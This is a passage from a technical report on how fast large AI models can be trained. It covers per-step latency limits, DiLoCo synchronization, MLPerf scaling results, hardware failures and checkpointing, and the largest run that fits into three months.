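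Faster hardware could also reduce the minimum. Cutting all delays by a factor of ten would bring it down to 0.36 milliseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this about the most that current technology could achieve, because a delay of 0.9 microseconds is only a few times as long as a chip takes to fetch data from its own memory. But Epoch AI found that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Larger NVLink groups do not change the formula, but they make it easier to get close to the minimum, and they reduce latency to the extent that messages avoid slower connections.

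### Spending chips on shorter steps

Developers usually divide a step so that each chip processes as many tokens per second as possible. Min simulated dividing it to make the step as short as possible, with the batch fixed at 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, every configuration had 1,024 copies of the model, each processing one sequence. The table shows the time per step in seconds.

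| | 1 pipeline group | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-way tensor parallelism | 2.10 | 1.28 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 8-way tensor parallelism | 1.08 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |

The conventional choice, with 4,096 H100s, takes 2.10 seconds per step. The fastest uses 32,768 and takes 0.56 seconds, so using eight times as many chips shortens the step by a factor of 3.75 but uses about twice as much chip time. Doubling the cluster again, to 65,536 chips, makes the step slightly longer.

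Pipeline groups help here by shortening the gradient exchange, because a chip that holds fewer layers has fewer gradients to send and receive. They don't shorten the arithmetic, since each copy has only one sequence and its groups take turns processing it. By Min's formulas, the conventional configuration needs about 1.75 seconds for the exchange and only 0.66 seconds for the arithmetic, with some overlap between them. Once four groups have made the exchange short, further groups only add overhead.

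Smaller models gained less from the same approach. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, eight times the chips shortened the step by a factor of 2.7, and for one with 8 billion, four times the chips shortened it by a factor of 1.7.

These are projections from a fitted model, and Min set the speed of the gradient exchange so that the conventional configuration would take 2.10 seconds. The simulation kept tensor parallelism within groups of eight GPUs and never divided a sequence among copies. The fastest step is still about 150 times as long as the 3.6-millisecond minimum. The point where adding chips stopped helping therefore depends on this hardware and this way of dividing the work, and chips with larger NVLink groups could probably shorten the step further.

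### Synchronizing less often

Copies of a model in different data centres cannot easily exchange gradients at every step. With DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, they do not have to. Each copy starts from the same parameters and takes many ordinary steps on its own share of the data. The system then calculates how far the copies have moved on average:

outer gradient = average over copies of (shared parameters − copy's parameters)

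A second optimizer treats this difference as a gradient and updates the shared parameters, using momentum from earlier rounds. All copies then continue from the updated parameters. In *DiLoCo* (2023), the copies synchronized every 500 steps, so they communicated 500 times less than in data parallelism.

DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth than data parallelism. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, simulated training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For the chips to spend 95% of their time on computation, data parallelism needed a connection of 324 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 34 when synchronizing every 100 steps and 13 when synchronizing every 300. Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024), in *OpenDiLoCo*, trained a model across two continents while keeping the chips 90 to 95% utilized.

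The original method still sends the whole model at once, so it reduces the total traffic but not the peak. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, also lets the copies ("learners") proceed at their own pace. It used 24 fragments and sent one at every step. Google DeepMind (2026) used this system to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions, over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* requires only approximate agreement between copies, so slow connections delay training less.

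Less frequent synchronization can make the model learn less from the same data. The table shows how the final loss differed from that of data parallelism when Charles and colleagues synchronized every 30 steps.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

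The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. Loss falls slowly with computation, so making up a small percentage of loss takes a larger percentage of extra computation. By their scaling law for data parallelism, making up the 1.1% for eight copies would take about 25% more computation, and making up the 0.3% for the largest model would take about 6% more. The forum post *intellect 1 release the first globally trained 10b parameter* gives a similar figure for OpenDiLoCo, 20% extra computation for a 1.1-billion-parameter model with four copies and 125 steps between exchanges.

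Google's newer results show hardly any penalty. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens with eight learners, averaged 69.8 on text tasks, compared with 70.1 for data parallelism. On image tasks the scores were 58.8 and 58.7. But test scores are a less sensitive measure than loss, so a small drop in data efficiency could go unnoticed.

DiLoCo does much less to reduce the number of steps. Eight copies that take 500 steps each use as much data as one copy that takes 4,000, but averaging them mostly removes noise, as a batch eight times as large would, and does not match the progress of 4,000 steps in sequence. In *DiLoCo*, a run with eight times as many sequential updates reached a better result than the eight copies did, but took eight times as long.

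Each of those steps also takes about as long as before. Within a copy, activations still have to pass through every layer in order, so the minimum of 3.6 milliseconds remains. At large scale, each DiLoCo copy is a cluster that uses data parallelism. DiLoCo removes the slow traffic between these clusters but leaves most of the traffic inside them, because the chips in a cluster still exchange gradients at every step. In that exchange, a chip receives about two numbers per parameter whether the cluster contains 100 copies of the model or 1,000.

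DiLoCo may reduce the number of steps indirectly, by making larger batches usable. For a model with 10 billion parameters, the formulas from Charles and colleagues give a lowest-loss batch size about three times as large with two DiLoCo copies as with data parallelism, and therefore a third as many steps. Even with a single copy, which saves no communication, the lowest-loss batch size is twice as large as with data parallelism and the loss is slightly lower. That gain must come from the second optimizer, since nothing else differs. The comparison was with AdamW, and the lowest-loss batch size is well below the largest batch a developer would use to finish quickly, so a very fast run could save far fewer steps.

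Min compared DiLoCo with ordinary training for the same number of steps, using a small amount of text repeated many times. DiLoCo did not consistently improve loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, by about 2 to 3 percentage points.

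## What happened when chips were added to a fixed training job

Researchers can test these limits by fixing the model, the data and the target quality and changing only the number of chips. Scaling efficiency is the speed-up divided by the factor by which the number of chips increased. For example, a cluster with four times as many chips that finishes in a third of the time has a scaling efficiency of 75%.

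### The race to train ImageNet classifiers

The first popular version of this test was to train ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, usually in 90 passes through them. *Scale out for large minibatch SGD* (Codreanu et al., 2017) reports that this took about 10 days on a single P100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2016.

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (2017), Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet in one hour, using 256 GPUs and batches of 8,192 images. They kept the accuracy at about 76% by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size. Such a high rate makes early training unstable, so they increased it gradually over the first five passes through the data.

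Five months later, *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba, Suzuki and Fukuda, 2017) reported a 15-minute run on 1,024 GPUs with batches of about 32,000 images. Each GPU still processed 32 images per step, and a step still lasted about a quarter of a second, so the whole speed-up came from taking about 3,500 steps instead of 14,000. Both runs used about 256 GPU-hours, close to the 240 hours of the single GPU, so communication between GPUs added very little time.

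The larger batch made it harder to maintain accuracy. Akiba and colleagues started training with a different optimizer, RMSprop, raised the learning rate more slowly and changed how the network normalizes its activations, but still reached only 74.9% accuracy. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (You et al., 2017) used LARS, which sets each layer's learning rate based on the size of its weights relative to its gradient. Its run, with batches of about 32,000 images, took 20 minutes on 2,048 Intel processors.

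Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, measured the effect of a larger batch more directly. They trained on Google's TPU chips, using half of a 512-core cluster for batches of 8,192 images and the whole cluster for batches of 16,384. The step counts in the table are calculated from the batch sizes.

| Batch size (images) | Steps | Minutes | Accuracy |
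|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 throughout | 14,100 | under 45 | 76.1% |
| 8,192, then 16,384 after 30 passes | 9,400 | under 30 | 76.1% |
| 16,384 throughout | 7,000 | 22 | 75.0% |

The hardware handled the doubled batch with near-perfect efficiency, but using the larger batch from the start lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. Waiting until a third of the way through the run to double the batch avoided this drop, which fits the finding that the critical batch size grows during training.

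The record continued to fall. *TF-Replicator* (2019), a paper on software for distributed training, cites a 2018 run by Jia and colleagues that took 6.6 minutes on 2,048 GPUs. In 2019, researchers at Fujitsu cut the time to 74.7 seconds, using 2,048 newer GPUs and batches of 81,920 images. Google got below 30 seconds in 2020 with 4,096 TPU chips.

Batch size was therefore the first obstacle in this contest. McCandlish and colleagues had estimated the critical batch size for ImageNet at about 15,000 images, and by their tradeoff curve a batch of 32,000 should need about twice as much data as one of 8,192. The record runs made 90 passes over the data at both sizes. The new training methods probably raised the critical batch size, but part of the penalty for the larger batch was lower accuracy.

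### Language models in MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast systems train models to a target quality. In June 2026 it added DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. The cloud company CoreWeave trained the model on three clusters that all used NVIDIA's GB300 chip and the same 8-bit number format.

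| Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes | Speed-up | Scaling efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,300 | 1 | – |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 12,700 | 1.79 | 90% |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,500 | 2.74 | 69% |

The second doubling of the chip count made training only 1.53 times as fast, and the largest cluster used 46% more chip time than the smallest. CoreWeave still described the scaling as near-linear in a statement in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

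These times alone don't show which limit caused the shortfall. If the batch grows with the cluster, the run still needs a minimum number of steps, and if the batch stays fixed, each step still spends nearly as long exchanging gradients. Either way, the duration is a fixed part plus a part that halves each time the number of chips doubles. Based on the first two results, the fixed part would be 0.64 minutes and the largest cluster should have taken 1.87 minutes. It took 8% longer, so both limits may have slowed it.

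Other results from the same round separate the two limits better. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single rack of GB300s, under rules that allow changes to the training settings. The run first took 475 minutes. Shortening the learning-rate warm-up to 150 steps cut this to 158 minutes, and also using a smaller batch cut it to 50. The hardware was the same each time, so the original settings had wasted most of the computation.

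A rack has 72 GPUs, so HPE's fastest run used at most 3,600 chip-minutes. The fastest run on the same model in that round took 7.07 minutes on 8,192 of the older GB200s, according to NVIDIA, or 58,000 chip-minutes. It used about 114 times as many chips as HPE's run and was about seven times as fast. Thousands of chips need a larger batch to stay busy, and the comparison shows how much computation a developer can save by choosing a batch for a small cluster. It is not a pure test of cluster size, because the two runs followed different rules.

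Communication added little time to that 8,192-GPU run, which Microsoft carried out. *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (2026) reports 1.273 seconds per step with 7,168 GPUs and 1.271 seconds with 8,192, with the same amount of work per GPU. Communication between racks added only about 0.02 seconds to each step beyond what overlapped with computation. Microsoft kept the most urgent traffic on the fast links inside each rack. At this size, the cluster could still grow without slowing its steps, as long as the batch grew with it, so batch size was a tighter limit than communication.

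DeepSeek-V3 is harder to divide among chips because its tokens must travel between experts. CoreWeave placed chips that exchange tokens in the same rack where possible, and warned that this traffic can otherwise dominate the run. Small models can also lose efficiency early because each step has less work to divide. Cisco tested language models with 8 billion and about 20 billion parameters and reported a scaling efficiency of 76 to 80% when it doubled the number of GPUs.

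### Newer chips and more chips

Records often combine a larger cluster with better hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V3 results for two generations of chip at two cluster sizes, in minutes:

| Chip | 4,096 chips | 8,192 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 4.38 | 3.34 |
| GB300 | 3.09 | 2.02 |

Doubling the number of GB200s made training 1.31 times as fast, while replacing 4,096 GB200s with the same number of GB300s made it 1.42 times as fast. The systems also differed in software and networks, so the chips may not explain the whole difference.

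The next generation, Vera Rubin, appeared in the November 2026 round. With 1,024 GPUs, it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 4.14 minutes, compared with 8.03 minutes for GB300s (NVIDIA, 2026). *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that 256 Vera Rubin GPUs took 16 minutes, so the scaling efficiency was about 97%. These clusters were much smaller than those in which CoreWeave's efficiency fell, so the result does not mean that the new chips have removed the problem. The largest clusters in the November round had 10,240 GPUs, all from the two older generations.

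Llama 3.1 405B has a longer record. The table combines results from CoreWeave, NVIDIA and Particle.news' *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training v5.1 With Blackwell Ultra*. Blackwell is the chip generation that includes the GB200.

| Round | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 2,048 Blackwell | 32.6 | 66,800 |
| June 2025 | 2,496 Blackwell | 27.3 | 68,200 |
| November 2025 | 2,560 Blackwell | 18.8 | 48,100 |
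| November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,200 |
| June 2026 | 4,096 GB300 | 9.8 | 40,000 |
| June 2026 | 8,192 GB200 | 7.1 | 57,900 |

Between June and November 2025, the best time fell by a factor of 2.7. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes this to twice as many GPUs and to faster training per GPU with a 4-bit number format. The two effects can be separated because the 2,560-GPU run used almost the same number of GPUs as the June run. It was 1.45 times as fast as the June run, and doubling the cluster made training another 1.88 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 94%.

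The same model took about 70 minutes to train on 2,048 H100s, the generation before Blackwell. By June 2026, the best run took a tenth of that time on four times as many chips. The added chips can explain at most a fourfold speedup, so better chips, number formats and software must account for at least a further factor of 2.5.

### Why a benchmark is not a full pretraining run

The benchmark covers only a tiny part of DeepSeek-V3's training, although CoreWeave announced its result under the headline "CoreWeave Trains DeepSeek-V3 in Two Minutes". DeepSeek trained the original model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters per token, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Even at their peak speed for 8-bit numbers, 8,192 GB300s could do less than 0.2% of that in two minutes.

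MLPerf runs begin at a fixed starting point and stop when the model reaches the target. At 1.27 seconds per step, Microsoft's seven-minute run had time for only about 330 steps, while a full run can take a million. The critical batch size changes during training, so the scaling efficiency measured over a few hundred steps may not hold for the rest of a full run. A later stage with a higher critical batch size could use more chips efficiently than the benchmark can.

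Fixed overhead also affects short runs more than long ones. HPE saved two thirds of its time by shortening the warm-up, but in a run of a million steps, a warm-up of a few thousand barely affects the duration. Failures affect long runs more. They rarely interrupt a seven-minute run but are routine in the production runs that NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* describes, which last weeks or months on up to hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A company can also repeat a benchmark until its settings suit the cluster, but no developer can rehearse a three-month run in full.

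### Utilization as clusters grow

Reports on longer training runs usually give utilization or processing speed instead of the time to reach a target. In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (2024), Fernandez and colleagues studied data parallelism in which each chip stores only part of the model and fetches the rest when needed. As clusters grew, communication took up more of each step and utilization fell. The problem was worse on newer hardware, where faster chips finish their arithmetic sooner and then wait for the network. Having each chip compute only part of the model became competitive, although standard advice had favoured data parallelism.

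In Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3, utilization fell from 43% on 8,192 H100s to 41% on 16,384, with the batch fixed at 16 million tokens. The larger cluster processed tokens about 1.86 times as fast, a scaling efficiency of 93%. Meta attributed the drop in utilization to the smaller share of the batch that each copy of the model received. A larger batch would have avoided the drop but might have needed more data, so the limit on batch size caused the loss here.

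The loss of efficiency can be similar in much smaller clusters. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, gives measurements for a 7-billion-parameter model on 16 to 256 A100s. With 16 times as many GPUs, training processed tokens 14 times as fast, and utilization fell from 53% to 46%. Utilization also varies widely for reasons other than cluster size. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21% utilization for pretraining on NVIDIA's recent B300 chips, even after optimization.

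*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. It reports the training speed of a model with 2 trillion parameters in two tests, one where the batch grew with the cluster and one where it stayed fixed. The table shows batch sizes converted to tokens and speeds in trillions of operations per second.

| Test | GPUs | Batch (million tokens) | Speed per GPU | Scaling efficiency |
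|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing batch | 4,096 | 34 | 1,079 | – |
| Growing batch | 8,192 | 67 | 1,084 | 100.5% |
| Growing batch | 12,288 | 101 | 1,060 | 98.2% |
| Fixed batch | 6,144 | 101 | 1,156 | – |
| Fixed batch | 12,288 | 101 | 1,060 | 91.7% |

Growing the batch looks better only because processing speed doesn't account for the extra data that larger batches need. For a run on 30 trillion tokens, the formula from Bergsma and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 163 million tokens. By the tradeoff curve, a run with batches of 101 million tokens would need about 34% more data than one with batches of 34 million to reach the same loss. Three times as many GPUs would therefore reach that loss only 2.2 times as fast, which lowers the scaling efficiency from 98% to 73%. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from much smaller models trained with AdamW, and these runs used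 Muon.

At 12,288 GPUs, each GPU already processed only one sequence of about 8,000 tokens per step. At one sequence per GPU, 100,000 GPUs would need batches of about 820 million tokens, five times the estimated critical batch size. To use a smaller batch, a developer would have to divide each sequence among several GPUs, which would then exchange more data for the same amount of arithmetic.

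## How failures and slow chips lengthen a run

The last factor in a run's duration is the share of time it spends making progress. In synchronous training, every copy of the model waits for the others' gradients, so one failed chip stops the whole cluster. The failure also wipes the chip's memory, including its part of the parameters. Engineers therefore regularly save checkpoints of the run's state, and after a failure all the chips restart from the latest one.

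### From failure to restart

First, engineers or monitoring software must notice the failure and find the faulty machine. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that failures with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Without such a message, the other chips wait for data until the software times out, by default after about 10 minutes. Frequent automatic checks of the network, GPUs and operating system cut detection time to between 2 and 60 seconds. Even so, one hang with no error message took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose.

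The system then replaces the machine and restarts the run. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed this at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs. Requesting a full new set of machines took up to five minutes, though keeping a few spare machines avoids most of that delay. Reconnecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, partly because the software had to compile code and load data. Even after much optimization, the whole process took up to 10 minutes at the largest size. The run must also repeat every step taken since the last checkpoint.

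### The time between failures

If chips fail independently, a cluster with twice as many chips has failures twice as often:

time between failures = chip-hours per failure ÷ number of chips

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports measurements from Meta's research clusters that fit this rule. Jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. The average time to failure fell by a factor of 145 with 128 times as many GPUs.

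*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of pretraining Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs. That is one every 3.1 hours, or one per 51,000 GPU-hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a run on eight times as many would have one every 23 minutes. Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, most of them in the GPUs.

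The number of chip-hours per failure varies. On one of Meta's research clusters, the failure rate varied sevenfold within a year as problems with drivers, storage and network links came and went. A few bad machines can also cause many of the failures. Meta reduced the share of large jobs that failed from 14% to 4% by identifying 40 such machines in its research clusters. Hardware also tends to be less reliable when it is new. In *SIGMA* (2025), the longest uninterrupted job on 1,440 to 2,048 new accelerators lasted 24 hours in March 2025 and 80 hours in July.

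The rule can predict too few failures for a much larger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, the rule would give one failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, but they put the actual figure at one every 18 minutes.

### How often to save

Saving takes time, but saving rarely leaves more work to repeat. A failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves, so it costs half an interval of work on average. Relative to the training time itself, the two costs add up to

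extra time = save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × time between failures)

This sum is smallest at

best interval = √(2 × save time × time between failures)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly formula. At the best interval, the run spends as much time saving as it does repeating lost work. Restart time does not appear in the formula because it does not depend on how often the run saves.

Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* applies the formula to Llama 3. The saved state is three four-byte numbers for each of 405 billion parameters, or 4.86 terabytes. Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes per second, so saving the state takes 2.43 seconds. The table adds a cluster eight times as large and a restart time of 10 minutes.

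| | 16,384 GPUs | 131,072 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Best interval between saves | 3.9 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Extra time for saving and repeated work | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| Extra time for restarts | 5.4% | 43% |

The estimate for 16,384 GPUs is in line with Meta's report that more than 90% of the elapsed time went to useful training. On the larger cluster, restarts are by far the bigger problem.

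### A faster run has just as many failures

To finish a given job sooner, a developer uses more chips for less time. The number of chip-hours stays roughly the same, and so does the expected number of failures:

expected failures = chip-hours in the run ÷ chip-hours per failure

If each of Llama 3's 419 interruptions stopped training for 10 minutes, the stops would total 70 hours on any number of chips. That is a small part of the 54 days in which they occurred. On eight times as many GPUs, however, the training itself would take less than 7 days, and the stops would add almost 3 more.

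The table shows how many hours the same job would take with stops of different lengths. It counts all 54 days as training time and leaves out time spent saving progress and redoing lost work.

| GPUs | Time between failures | No stops | 30-second stops | 3-minute stops | 10-minute stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 1,296 | 1,299 | 1,317 | 1,366 |
| 131,072 | 23 minutes | 162 | 165 | 183 | 232 |
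| 1,048,576 | 2.9 minutes | 20 | 24 | 41 | 90 |

Saving checkpoints and repeating lost work are less of an obstacle to a short run. At the best interval between saves, they take 27 hours in total on 16,384 GPUs, 10 hours on 131,072 and 3 hours on a million, because the total falls with the square root of the number of chips. The total restart time doesn't fall, and it may rise because large clusters take longer to reconnect.

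The number of failures for a given job is only roughly fixed. Faster chips need fewer chip-hours to finish the job, so they have fewer failures if they are equally reliable. Maintenance depends on calendar time. Llama 3's training had 47 planned interruptions, almost one a day, and a one-week run could postpone most maintenance. But a developer who builds a huge new cluster for a short run may have to use the hardware while it is least reliable, unless other jobs run on it first.

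### Recovering without a full restart

Spare machines remove the wait for a replacement. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spare machines for a cluster of 60. Larger clusters need proportionally fewer, because simultaneous failures are rare. ByteDance calculated that four spares are enough for 1,024 machines 99% of the time. Its jobs resumed about 11 times as fast with spares as when the system requested all machines again.

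Google's clusters can also rearrange their connections. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which optical switches can join 144 blocks of 64 chips in any combination. Four jobs with 2,048 chips each leave 16 blocks as spares.

Saving to the memory of other machines reduces the repeated work to about one step, but it can slow training if the copying competes with it. In *FFTrainer* (2025), frequent saving in the background made steps about seven times as long. Wan and colleagues avoided this by sending small pieces of data whenever the connections were idle, so saving at every step slowed training by less than 1%. They store each machine's copy outside the group of machines it works with most closely, because ByteDance often removes a whole group when it can't quickly tell which machine is faulty.

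The biggest improvement comes from letting the healthy chips continue training when others fail. Hardware failures interrupted the training of Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) several times an hour. The system dropped the affected group of chips and carried on at about 97% of full speed until the group recovered. Each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more under the old method.

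Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar system on 98,000 GPUs, which held 12 copies of a model. If a GPU fails, its copy stops and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the copy fetches the current parameters from a healthy one while the others compute the next step. It contributes a gradient of zero to that step, then applies the same update as the others, so all the copies match again.

In the test, a failure stalled training for about three minutes, and the return of the repaired copy stalled it for another 100 seconds. Two software faults, which Meta has since addressed, accounted for 90 seconds of this. With a failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would spend about 80% of its time on useful work without those faults, about 72% with the stalls as measured, and 44% with full restarts. In smaller experiments on 256 GPUs, removing and returning copies had no noticeable effect on the finished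 model.

This cluster loses one twelfth of its speed during a repair. A cluster with twice as many copies would lose a copy twice as often, but each copy would be half as large a share of the total. The proportion of speed lost to missing copies therefore does not grow with the cluster, but the loss from stalls that affect every chip does.

The table compares the share of useful time in several large runs. The last two rows are Meta's estimates.

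| Run | Chips | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | over 90% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 | several groups of 8,960 | 93% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, full restarts | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, continuing with fewer copies | about 100,000 | 80% |

Companies define useful time differently. The figure for Gemini 2.5 includes all the time its chips spent computing, but about 4.5% of the steps were repeats or rollbacks for debugging. Excluding those steps, useful time was about 89% of the total.

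### Silent errors and slow chips

A defective chip can return wrong numbers without any error message. Its gradient goes into the average, so the error spreads to every copy of the model. Google expected such errors to affect the training of its first *Gemini* (2023) models every week or two.

Silent errors are hard to trace. In Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions from numerical problems came from seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty GPUs. A delay of eight hours matters little in a three-month run but would lengthen a one-day run by a third.

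Repeating the computation can help find a faulty machine faster. If one of 24 machines is faulty, ByteDance's method divides them into six groups of four and reruns a smaller version of the job in each group. It then forms six new groups, none of which contains two machines from the same old group, and repeats the test. The faulty machine is the only one that was in a failing group both times. Google immediately repeats any step that produces suspicious values and compares the results from each chip, which usually identifies the faulty one within minutes. In the Gemini 2.5 run, it repeated 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real hardware errors.

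Slow chips can delay a run as much as failed ones, because every step waits for the slowest chip. *MCCL* (2026) warns that such problems can persist for thousands of steps. In *Guard* (2026), finding and excluding slow machines cut the average step from 17 seconds to 10 and the variation between runs from 20% to 1%.

Faulty hardware may not be the usual cause of delays, though. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,079 ByteDance jobs on at least 128 GPUs and simulated how fast each would have been if no chip had lagged behind. Delays made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower. Many of the delays came from an uneven division of layers among pipeline groups, from texts of different lengths, or from pauses while programs freed unused memory. Larger jobs were not slowed more, although only 3.6% used 5,000 GPUs or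 more. A persistently slow chip lengthens every step, so it lengthens short and long runs by the same percentage, unlike a restart.

### Whether failures limit very short runs

Epoch AI argues that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. It estimates the cluster size at which failures would come as fast as the cluster could save its progress. With one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours and 2.5 seconds per save, that size is about 70 million GPUs. Saving to the memory of four other GPUs takes only 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million. If models grow along with clusters, the limit is in the billions or higher. A million-GPU cluster would need only 480 spare machines, or 0.4% of the total, even if each replacement took a day.

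These limits depend on how long it takes to save the model's state, but restarting takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that loading Llama 3's state from storage takes about 5 minutes, and a cluster of 600,000 GPUs would already have a failure every 5 minutes. Loading from the memory of other GPUs would be faster, but the system would still have to detect the failure and reconnect the chips.

Failures can also strike during a restart. A formula in Epoch AI's appendix gives the average time needed to complete a task that has to begin again after every failure:

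average time = time between failures × (e^(task length ÷ time between failures) − 1)

On a million GPUs, with a failure every 2.9 minutes, a restart that normally takes 10 minutes would take 88 minutes on average because further failures would interrupt it. The Llama 3 job would then last about 27 days, compared with 10 days on 131,072 GPUs. This is a worst case, because a system could replace a second failed machine without beginning the restart again. But if every failure forces a full restart, adding chips can eventually make a run longer.

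Google's simulations in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also show large losses. They assume each chip fails once a year, about six times as often as in the Llama 3 run. The table shows the share of time that is useful under ordinary data parallelism.

| Simulated chips | Full restarts | Continuing with fewer chips |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% |
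| 2,400,000 | 18% | 40% |

Using 16 times as many chips therefore makes training only 4 times as fast with full restarts, and about 7 times as fast if the healthy chips continue. With 16 DiLoCo learners that do not wait for one another, training is about 14 times as fast.

For a run of about a week, Google's recovery times would be short enough. With 30-second stops, the Llama 3 job would lose 3.5 hours on 131,072 GPUs, or about 2% of its duration. The hypothetical 100-minute run on 10 million chips would be much harder to protect. It uses 16.7 million chip-hours, so at Llama 3's failure rate it would have about 330 failures, one every 18 seconds. Stops of 30 seconds would add almost three hours. Each stop would have to last less than 2 seconds to keep the total delay under 10 minutes.

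## The shortest possible duration of a large run, and why real runs last longer

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined the limits on the number of steps and the time per step in one model and calculated the largest run that fits into three months. Their equations also give the shortest time for a run of a given size.

### The largest run that fits into three months

The model covers runs far larger than any that exist, so it needs rules for how a run's proportions change with its training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 for getting the lowest loss from a given amount of compute. Training compute is then 120 × N², where N is the number of parameters, so 100 times the compute trains a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data. The number of layers grows as N^0.27.

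Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows in inverse proportion to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a better model could still remove. They reason that the better a model already predicts text, the more examples it takes to detect its remaining errors. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, the critical batch size then grows only as compute to the power 1/6, so a million times the compute allows a batch ten times as large.

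A program then tries every way of dividing a step among a given number of chips and looks for the smallest cluster that meets the deadline. It accounts for the speed of the memory inside each chip and of the links within and between machines. It ignores failures and part of the time attention takes, and it assumes that every expert in a mixture-of-experts model gets an equal share of the tokens. All these simplifications make the results optimistic.

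The largest possible run follows from the minimum time per step. A run with N parameters and batch size B takes 20N ÷ B steps, and each step takes at least 4 × layers × latency per operation. To finish within a given duration, the model can have at most

largest N = duration × B ÷ (80 × layers × latency per operation)

With batches of 4 million tokens, 100 layers and 9 microseconds per operation, the largest model that any number of chips could train in three months has about 400 trillion parameters. Training it would take about 2 × 10³¹ floating-point operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 40,000 times smaller.

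Chips become inefficient well before that point. Suppose a chip stays busy only if it holds a block of at least d × d weights and processes at least m tokens at a time. Dividing the model and the batch into the smallest pieces that meet this condition gives the largest efficient cluster for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token:

chips = B × N ÷ (4 × layers × d² × m)

The number of useful chips grows in proportion to N, but the compute grows as N². A larger model therefore takes longer even on the largest cluster it can use efficiently.

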